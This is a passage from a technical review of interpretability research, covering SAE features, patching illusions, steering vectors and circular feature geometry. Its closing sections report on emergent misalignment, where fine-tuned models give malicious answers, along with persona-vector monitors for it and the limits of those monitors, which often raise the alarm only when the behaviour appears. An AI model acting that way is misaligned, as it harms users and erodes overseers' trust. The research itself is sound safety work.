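One can also change the weights that produce a direction's readings, rather than the activations. Dabbah and Boag (2024), in *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, estimated how tightly a direction's readings constrain the weights of the layers before it. Their measure uses the set of weight settings near the trained ones that change the readings by less than a small mean squared error ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set falls roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If the readings depend independently on k weights, λ is k/2, so a higher value means that keeping the readings the same constrains more of the network.

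One experiment compared 500 SAE decoder directions with 500 random directions in layer 9 of GPT-2, and counted only readings above a threshold of one standard deviation. The estimated λ averaged 60.7 for the SAE directions and 21.9 for the random ones. A single cutoff put all but 4 of the 1,000 directions in the right group.

Intervening on the activations worked nearly as well. For each direction, Dabbah and Boag replaced the 16 strongest readings with the direction's average reading and measured the change in the model's predictions. This misclassified 10 of the 1,000 directions. However, an SAE direction has unusually strong top readings, so replacing them also changes the activation vector more. The test therefore doesn't separate the model's sensitivity to a direction from the size of the change.

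SAE directions are clearly not typical random directions, but the controls were isotropic. A reader of the post suggested combinations of SAE latents or differences between real activations as a harder comparison. The theory also didn't predict which group would score higher. One could have expected a random direction to depend on more weights because it mixes the outputs of many computations, and Dabbah and Boag say they weren't sure what to expect. The measure separates the two groups very well, but it is less clear what property of a feature it measures.

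### The patching illusion

Patching along a direction that the network does not use can still change the output in exactly the expected way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. A network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The signal runs only through h₃, because h₁ does not affect the output, and h₂ could affect it but is always zero.

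Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = −1 into x = 1.

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (−1, 0, −1) for x = −1.
2. Their projections onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 v = (−1, −1, 0).
3. The patched values are (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

The patch changes the output from 1 to −1, as if v carried the value of x, even though it leaves h₃ unchanged. This works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ affects the output. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. Ablation is also misleading here, because removing v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and reduces the output to 0.

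Something similar can happen in a transformer's MLP neurons. The MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 residual dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity never reach the rest of the network. A property that shows up in those dimensions can have the same role as h₁.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". They tried to make the model answer "John" by patching from the same sentence with the first two names swapped. They chose the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They measured success by the drop in the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A drop of more than 100 percent means that the model, on average, prefers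 the wrong name.

| What they patched | Drop in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP neurons, only the part of it that reaches the residual stream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that the relevant attention heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

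The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that isn't passed on to the rest of the network is removed, and patching every neuron at once has no useful effect. The residual direction passes both tests. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction that the researchers computed separately from what the later attention heads respond to. The strongest evidence against the MLP direction comes from another control. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction in the neuron activations, and its effect was even larger.

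### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. An example is h₃ in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output depends only on the component of the activation along (0, 2, 1), and the component of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), along that vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this component alone changes the output from 1 to 0.6, while patching with all of h₃ changes it to −1, so only 20 percent of the effect remains.

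The 20 percent depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one gives the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say that this would make the loss worse. Neither version of the test can single out h₃, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40 percent of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The objection therefore holds for the small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden coordinates swaps the roles of the faithful and illusory directions. They call the GPT-2 direction an illusion partly because they treat attention heads and MLPs as separate units, which such a rotation would mix.

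Wu and colleagues also regard 4 percent changed answers as a failure to find anything, compared with about 70 percent in the residual stream. They point out that log-odds can exaggerate a change. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds drop by half, but nothing of interest has happened. In GPT-2, though, the average preference for the right name is about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent drop in log-odds would bring it to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial shift even if it rarely changes the answer. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so success is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in general.

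Both sides expect such directions to be common in MLPs, but they disagree about what to call them. Wu and colleagues consider them real facts about distributed representations, while Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network takes part in the task. Makelov and colleagues' view seems more convincing as an account of what the network does on ordinary inputs, particularly given the result with random weights.

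No input to the small network can produce the patched values (0, −1, 1), because h₂ is always zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions on real networks also produce activations outside the natural distribution. They argue that this is harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers, and harmful when it activates a normally inactive pathway. Activating such a pathway is no problem for someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines an account of how the network normally works.

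### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows which successful interventions on a real network work for the right reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The simplest version adds ReLU units with thresholds just above the highest value that any test sentence produces, so the units stay inactive on those sentences but an intervention can activate them. Switching the units off afterwards shows which successful interventions depended on them.

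A search that rewards only the right output will often find a direction that relies on a shortcut, if one is available. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". On this task, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathway when it was one of the three kinds that drive individual neurons outside their normal range. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was 0.2 to 7 percent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

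Rejecting interventions that land far from natural activations does not solve the problem. On the he-or-she task, interventions that succeeded through planted pathways tended to land closer to natural activations than those that succeeded genuinely. A test on later layers worked better for Liu and Chen. It holds each neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer and measures how much of the model's preference disappears.

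In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception came from Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the one along which activations varied most. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes then looked suspicious. These results are reassuring about only one kind of illusion, because the test catches 80 to 94 percent of planted successes that push single neurons out of range but at most 2.6 percent of those that use an unusual combination of normal values. The experiments also intervene on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already recommended searching, and not on MLP neurons.

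### Different vectors with the same steering effect

Even when steering with a vector v works, other vectors may work too. For small changes, adding αv changes the output by approximately αJv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the sensitivity of each output to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. Such a v₀ always exists among MLP neurons when the layer is wider than the residual stream, but it may not exist in the residual stream itself. Makelov and colleagues found no residual stream direction after layer 8 of GPT-2 that leaves every later component unaffected.

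Non-uniqueness has a simpler cause when the researcher measures only one trait, such as formality. Let g be the gradient of the formality score. Steering by αv changes the score by about α⟨g, v⟩, a single number, which cannot determine a vector with thousands of entries. If g = (1, 0), for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) raise formality equally and can be distinguished only by their other effects.

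Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested whether adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changes the output. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts and scored the generated texts with automatic classifiers. Scores with and without the perpendicular vector differed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they treat as equivalence.

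In this test, however, the added vector has length one, while v is as long as the difference of means. If v has length 10, the addition changes v's direction by less than 6 degrees, so similar results are to be expected.

Another experiment used random vectors of the same length as v and measured changes in the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector to v moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as v itself had. In Llama, the figure was 54 to 84 percent. These numbers would be close to zero if most directions had no effect on the output.

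Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the logits for v and v + v⊥ were closer together than the logits for v and an unrelated random vector. The first distance was 0.47 to 0.73 times the second. But geometry alone would give a ratio below one. If all three vectors have length L and are nearly perpendicular, v and v + v⊥ are L apart, while v and the random vector are about √2 L apart, which gives a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's ratios are all close to this value. Llama's are lower because its steering vectors move the logits more than random vectors of the same length do. So the experiment is better evidence that Llama's steering vectors differ from random vectors than that they are interchangeable with other vectors.

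They also compared v with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54 but led to similar scores. Very different vectors may steer equally well, or neither may have had much effect, especially since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing it should reverse any real effect. Either way, a change in one trait does not show that v is the network's direction for that trait. In one Gemma layer, SAEs with partly random decoder directions matched the editing scores of trained SAEs, which also supports this conclusion.

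### Detecting a concept and steering with it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same directions work well for both detection and steering. They used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and took 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contain it. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense.

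In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by pushing so hard that the text turns to nonsense.

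Prompting the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection but steered less well than prompting or fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering, and it did well at both.

A direction can thus be a good detector without giving good control over the output. The poor result for SAEs is harder to interpret, because the test relies on an automatic description of each latent. If the description is wrong, the SAE gets a low score even if the latent has a clear and consistent effect. The other methods learn from examples that fit the description, so such an error doesn't lower their scores.

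Later work suggests that this mattered. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to help choose and label latents, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) starts from the finding that some interpretable latents steer better than others, and selects latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's next-token predictions. A description based on the texts that activate a latent may not predict what amplifying it does.

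## Features that need more than one direction

Probing, steering and ablation along a direction all treat a feature as one number. Engels and colleagues argue that some features, such as the day of the week, need several numbers at once.

### Features that do not split

Engels and colleagues give each feature a small subspace instead of a single direction:

h = Σ V_i f_i

Here f_i is a short list of numbers, and the columns of the matrix V_i are the directions that those numbers scale. If each V_i has only one column, this is the ordinary additive model.

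Any two ordinary features also span a plane. Engels and colleagues count a plane as a single, "irreducible" feature only if it can't be split into independent or mutually exclusive parts. Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes to splitting:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and it is zero for independent features such as French and dogs.
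- The mixture index is the largest share of the feature's points that fit in a thin band around some line.

A circle has a high separability index, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however we rotate the axes. It has a low mixture index, because a thin band covers only a small part of it.

To find candidates, the researchers sorted the latents of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder (SAE) into 1,000 groups with similar decoder directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the resulting clouds of points. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each of these groups, the days, months or years lie in order around a circle. The researchers could not explain why they could interpret so few of the other high-scoring groups.

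### One direction at a time

In this example, the seven days lie at equal steps of about 51 degrees around a circle of radius 1. The table gives each day's projection onto three directions in the circle's plane.

| Direction | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Midway between Saturday and Sunday | 0.22 | −0.62 | −1 | −0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
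| A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

An observer would reasonably label the first direction "Monday" and the second "weekend". Readings along every other direction in the plane also rise and fall smoothly over the week. But Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading along the first direction, as do Saturday and Sunday along the second.

The third direction gives each day its own reading and separates the days as well as any single direction can. Yet its closest readings are only 0.19 apart, while neighboring days are 0.87 apart on the circle, so a little noise would make those days hard to tell apart. The readings also put the days out of order, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the network also stores times between the days, such as late on Monday, some different times will again share a reading.

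So any direction within a feature's own plane can be meaningful, but this does not extend to the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 2 percent of its length in a given plane. The day of the week therefore changes the reading along that direction by at most about 0.02, and other features would easily obscure that change.

### What models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

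In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the day or month token to another position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's preferred answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did. They also tried points off the circle in one layer of Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. These experiments are good evidence that later layers can read the day or month from the plane.

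Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months using ordinary addition rather than by moving around a circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 around layer 18 and later converts 14 to February. When they patched the relevant subspace from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never named a month. At the last token, where the sum appears, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25.

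The addition itself still uses circles, though with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. A circle with period T stores the number n as

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

so the computation needs both coordinates of each number. (Period 2 is an exception. The sine is always zero, and a single direction for odd and even is enough.) Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of this work, and removing them cuts accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. The case for planes therefore survives in this model, but the planes that do the arithmetic are not the calendar circles that first drew attention.

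Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the same model by training its readings toward perfect circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, about as much as ordinary fine-tuning achieved. But when they copied only the sharpened readings into the original model, accuracy was 37.3 percent, and copying a random subspace of the same size also had almost no effect. Training toward circles helped, but most of the improvement came from changes outside the planes that the training targeted.

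### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), which might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

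The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe can still read the count from such a curve, just as height alone tells us how far along an upright coiled spring a point is. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt the model's predictions only where a new line was due. Replacing the average vector for one count with that for another changed whether the model broke the line.

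The next step would be difficult with a single direction. An attention head compares the count i with the line width k through an inner product. If the model stored both along one line, the result would be proportional to i × k. For a width of 50, that product rises steadily from 2,000 at 40 characters to 2,450 at 49, so it doesn't mark the end of the line. If the counts and widths lie on curves instead, the head can rotate one set of vectors so that the inner product peaks when the count is slightly below the width. The researchers found heads that do this. Before the rotation, count and width vectors had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and afterwards the best-matched pairs had a cosine similarity of nearly 1.

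It would also be hard to keep 150 counts distinguishable along one ray, because the model would need some very long vectors, and normalization would shrink the differences between them.

Ten latents follow the same curve. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Together they reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The latents are easier to discover, because researchers don't need to know in advance that the model counts characters, but they split one simple mechanism into many parts and interactions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar latents in open models, but their automatic labels often didn't describe their role in counting.

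### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

The weekday circle shows why SAEs break curves into pieces. A latent's activity can't be negative, so covering the plane takes at least three latents. Suppose three latents point 120 degrees apart, with one at Monday. They can rebuild all seven days, but every day except Monday needs two of them, and their total activity averages 1.64 per day. With seven latents, one for each day, the total is 1 per day. A penalty on activity therefore favors a separate latent for each day.

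*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defines capture as a small, fixed group of latents spanning the whole feature, and tiling as different latents covering different parts of it. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, and the researchers admit they are partly hoping that the word fits real activations.) They trained five SAE designs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found neither clean capture nor clean tiling. The SAEs needed many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve has dimensions, and the latents overlapped. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for every tenth year, while others tracked the decade.

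Standard tests of single latents can miss that a latent belongs to a circle. With a threshold above 0.62, for example, a latent that points at Monday activates only for Monday and would get a high description score.

The same study suggests that curves also help explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different latents, since an SAE can divide a curve in many equally good ways. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents occupy much the same region in each run.

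Recovering a whole curve requires working out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, but this method failed for the days, colors and temperatures in the Llama study. A statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other worked better. It recovered known groups for temperature, color and political bias, and revealed a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The researchers still consider such grouping an unreliable workaround.

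### Regions instead of directions

Black and colleagues raise a different problem, which affects even features that need only one direction. Suppose that r is the reading along v, and that a later layer computes

cougar = ReLU(r), cheetah = 3 × ReLU(r − 2).

At r = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, and at r = 2 they are 2 and 0, so doubling the reading only makes the network more confident. At r = 4 they are 4 and 6, and the network answers "cheetah". The direction is the same, but its effect has changed because a second neuron has switched on. Black and colleagues saw this kind of change in an image classifier when they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar.

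In a ReLU network, each later neuron divides the activation space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, these boundaries cut the space into regions called polytopes. Inside a polytope P, no neuron switches, so the rest of the network is a fixed linear map plus a constant:

g(h) = A_P h + b_P

A direction has a consistent effect within one polytope but can have a different effect in another. Black and colleagues therefore propose polytopes, or groups of neighboring ones, as the better unit. They label each polytope with a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on.

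There are far too many polytopes to interpret individually. A ReLU layer with 768 input dimensions and 3,072 neurons, the sizes in the smallest GPT-2, can create more than 10⁷⁰⁰. Black and colleagues grouped nearby activations and found that the groups often had a single meaning even where directions did not. This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because similar inputs produce similar activations even in untrained networks.

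The scaling problem is also less serious in transformers, because layer normalization keeps a block from distinguishing (3, 4) from (6, 8). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions this as a possible reason that networks store features as directions. But normalization does not help when one feature grows and the others stay the same, as in steering, because this changes the direction of the whole vector.

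Several steering experiments show that a fixed direction can stop working as the activation moves:

- In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions should have followed a bell curve of fixed width whose center the researchers tried to shift. Steering in a straight line distorted the predictions, while steering along the curve of natural activations kept them much closer to the target.
- *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that the best steering direction differs between clusters of activations, often by a lot, although its curved method does worse than a straight line in a few cases.
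- *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved activations from one weekday to another. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors.

A flat circle alone would not cause these jumps. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday is closest to Wednesday and then to Thursday for about 29 percent of its length in total, so a model that used only the angle should output both days along the way. The jumps suggest that the real curve leaves the plane, or that the model uses more than the angle.

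Black and colleagues accept that some directions have clear meanings, and they ask for a description of the range of activations within which each meaning holds.

### The case for keeping directions

Circles may themselves be made of one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles, like the one for months, can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions. For example, seven weekday features, each with its own direction, would form a circle if the network compressed them into a plane and placed related days side by side. The irreducibility test can't rule this out, because it would separate seven mutually exclusive features in seven dimensions but count them as a single irreducible feature after compression into a plane. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and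 involves no intervention.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest general case for one-dimensional features. It proves that if activations are sums of a few features from a large fixed set, that set is essentially the only efficient way to describe the activations. It also predicts that larger SAEs will keep the common features that smaller ones find. In two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that many directions are stable. The paper is weaker evidence about weekdays, because its uniqueness proof assumes that features occur in every combination, and days mostly exclude one another.

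Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, try to separate one-dimensional from multidimensional features within a single activation vector. If a text becomes slightly more French, its activation moves along the French direction, where the French part of the vector already points. If a feature is stored on a circle, a small change of angle moves the activation at a right angle to its position. So the part of a vector that lies along the directions of its possible small changes should come mostly from one-dimensional features. The method worked in a small network with known features of both kinds. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the one-dimensional part, except in tasks with known curved geometry. However, the researchers measured that content with a linear readout, which may favor features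 stored along lines.

The two sides often describe the same activation vectors in different words, so moving an activation around the circle can't show which side is right. A better test would use an input that requires the network to represent two days at once. On a unit circle, Monday and Thursday add up to a vector of length 0.45 that points between Tuesday and Wednesday. If later layers can still recover both days, the network must be storing them separately, in more than two dimensions. If later layers confuse the pair with a day in between, the circle is the better description.

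Another test is whether one operation works for all values. A researcher could fit a rotation on some character counts and check whether it predicts how the network treats the others. The attention heads that compare character count with line width seem to work this way, since one matrix aligns the whole range of counts with the right widths. There would be no reason to expect this if the network represented the counts with ten unrelated features.

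Comparing SAEs of different sizes could also help show whether latents are the network's own units, especially for smooth quantities like character count, which have no natural dividing points. If they are, they should appear at the same places on the curve in every SAE, but if they only divide up a continuous curve, their places should shift and their number should keep growing as the SAE grows. Gurnee and colleagues report that the counting latents reappear in SAE-like dictionaries of different sizes, though some split further according to line width.

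## Inferring what a network has learned from its directions

Suppose a language model's activations project far onto some direction for French texts but not for other texts. A researcher might conclude that the activations contain information about French, that the model stores French along this exact direction, or that the model uses the direction to predict the next word. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and a researcher can easily test one but report another.

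### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature. The table applies them to French.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Presence | The activations contain some information about whether a text is French | A decoder that predicts this better than a predictor that does not see the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A particular type of decoder, such as a linear probe, can read it accurately | An error below a stated limit |
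| 3. Identification | This direction is the one along which the network stores French | A method that recovers the network's own directions, apart from their order, sign and scale |
| 4. Substitution | The features found so far contain what later layers need | Unchanged behavior when a reconstruction from those features replaces the activations |
| 5. Causal use | The French feature affects the output through a stated pathway | Steering or ablation that changes behavior through that pathway |
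| 6. Explanation | An account based on features describes the computation | Correct predictions about interventions that nobody used to build the account |

Evidence for one claim in the table does not always support the claims above it. For example, several very different vectors can steer a model equally well, so evidence of causal use does not establish identification.

Identifying a feature's direction does not guarantee causal use either. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Bal (2026) in which 22 known features each had a closely matching decoder direction in an SAE. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the matching latents stayed inactive whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded SAE up to 17 did, so ablating them would change nothing.

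A substitute built from features can match the original model without fully explaining it. Some methods for tracing a model's computation add back whatever their features miss as an error term. The substitute then matches the original model exactly on a given prompt, but part of the match comes from computation that nobody has interpreted.

### Directions for character traits

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues (2025) used persona vectors, directions for character traits such as "evil", to monitor, predict and reduce such changes.

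A persona vector is the mean activation with a trait minus the mean activation without it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a similar method for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they write five system prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite. Combining each prompt with 30 questions gives 150 activation vectors on each side. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two means, scaled to length one.

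During fine-tuning, they regularly run the same 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations. If h̄₀ is the average before fine-tuning and h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k, the model has moved along the trait direction d by ⟨h̄ₖ − h̄₀, d⟩. Because the prompts don't change, this number measures a change in the model.

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a regressor on four datasets to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 checkpoints.

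| Input to the regressor | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge (linear) | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One "evil" persona vector | Ridge (linear) | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the total shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven style directions, such as humor and formality | Random forest | 36.9% | – |
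| Seven random directions | Random forest | 43.9% | – |

With the same linear regressor, the single persona vector classified 84.6 percent of checkpoints correctly, compared with 81.0 percent for the seven traits. Much of the seven-trait monitor's advantage therefore comes from combining the readings nonlinearly.

Seven random directions were still enough to detect more than half of the dangerous checkpoints. Fine-tuning moves the average activation a long way, so almost any projection picks up part of the movement. A random direction can therefore help predict misalignment without representing anything related to it.

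Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers, to distinguish misalignment from general movement in the trait readings. In the LLaMA model, training on harmless answers moved the readings 72 percent as far as training on dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was 21 percent as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9 percent of safe ones.

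This is good evidence that the trait readings contain accessible information about misalignment, but it does not identify the model's own directions for the seven traits. The directions overlap, and different ones matter most for the prediction in different models. Nghiem and colleagues advise against reading the traits as separate probes, so a drop along "honesty" does not show that a model has become less honest. The monitor also doesn't usually give advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behavior crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4.

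### Steering with a toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, provide stronger evidence of causal use. They worked at OpenAI with an SAE of 2.1 million latents trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields and measured how much each latent's average activity rose on 44 test prompts.
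2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 latents that rose strongly.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten most.

The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" latent, responds mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Because the ten were the best of 1,000, they would look effective partly by luck. But subtracting their directions also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is separate evidence because the filtering had used only the effect of adding them to the original model.

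Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters in pre-training, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from such a character, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the character and all its other behavior. This fits some of the evidence, such as the finding that models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. But no single latent reproduced the mix of misbehavior in any fine-tuned model, and the researchers describe their understanding of the relationship as limited. The work shows that the directions can be used causally, but it gives only part of an explanation. It also relies on one SAE, so we cannot tell whether another would find the same ten directions.

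### Screening training data

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples reached 25 percent of the health advice data and 75 percent of the code data. The increased activity at 5 percent is a useful warning about the data, but it does not show that the model is already misaligned. The latent also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to select it.

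Directions can also help decide which examples to remove. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Minegishi and colleagues (2026) on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples whose features lay closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. Removing the same number at random helped less, but using a language model to judge which examples to remove worked about as well as using the features.

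In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted lessons in preference data, which pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. They test which SAE latents differ significantly between preferred and rejected answers, and treat each difference as a hypothesis about what training will teach the model. Using this method, they find that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak.

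The researchers tested their remedies on known traits, such as overconfidence, which they planted in 5 percent of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The model acquired every trait. One remedy, which they compare to a method of Chen and colleagues, adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, so that the model needs to learn less of the trait itself to fit the data. This and two other remedies usually reduced the trait substantially. Removing individual tokens worked less well for traits spread over a whole text.

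### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it. In "subliminal learning", a teacher model with a trait, such as a favorite animal, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the student's activations shift increasingly towards the teacher's trait direction during the first 1,000 training steps. For a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait, similarity to the trait direction stayed at about 0.1.

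*The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that patching the teacher components that write the trait into the output reduced the transfer by 46 to 52 percent relative to patching the same number of randomly chosen components. This result comes from one pair of models and one type of data. The paper also reports that projections onto a trait-specific state identify the training tokens most likely to pass the trait on.

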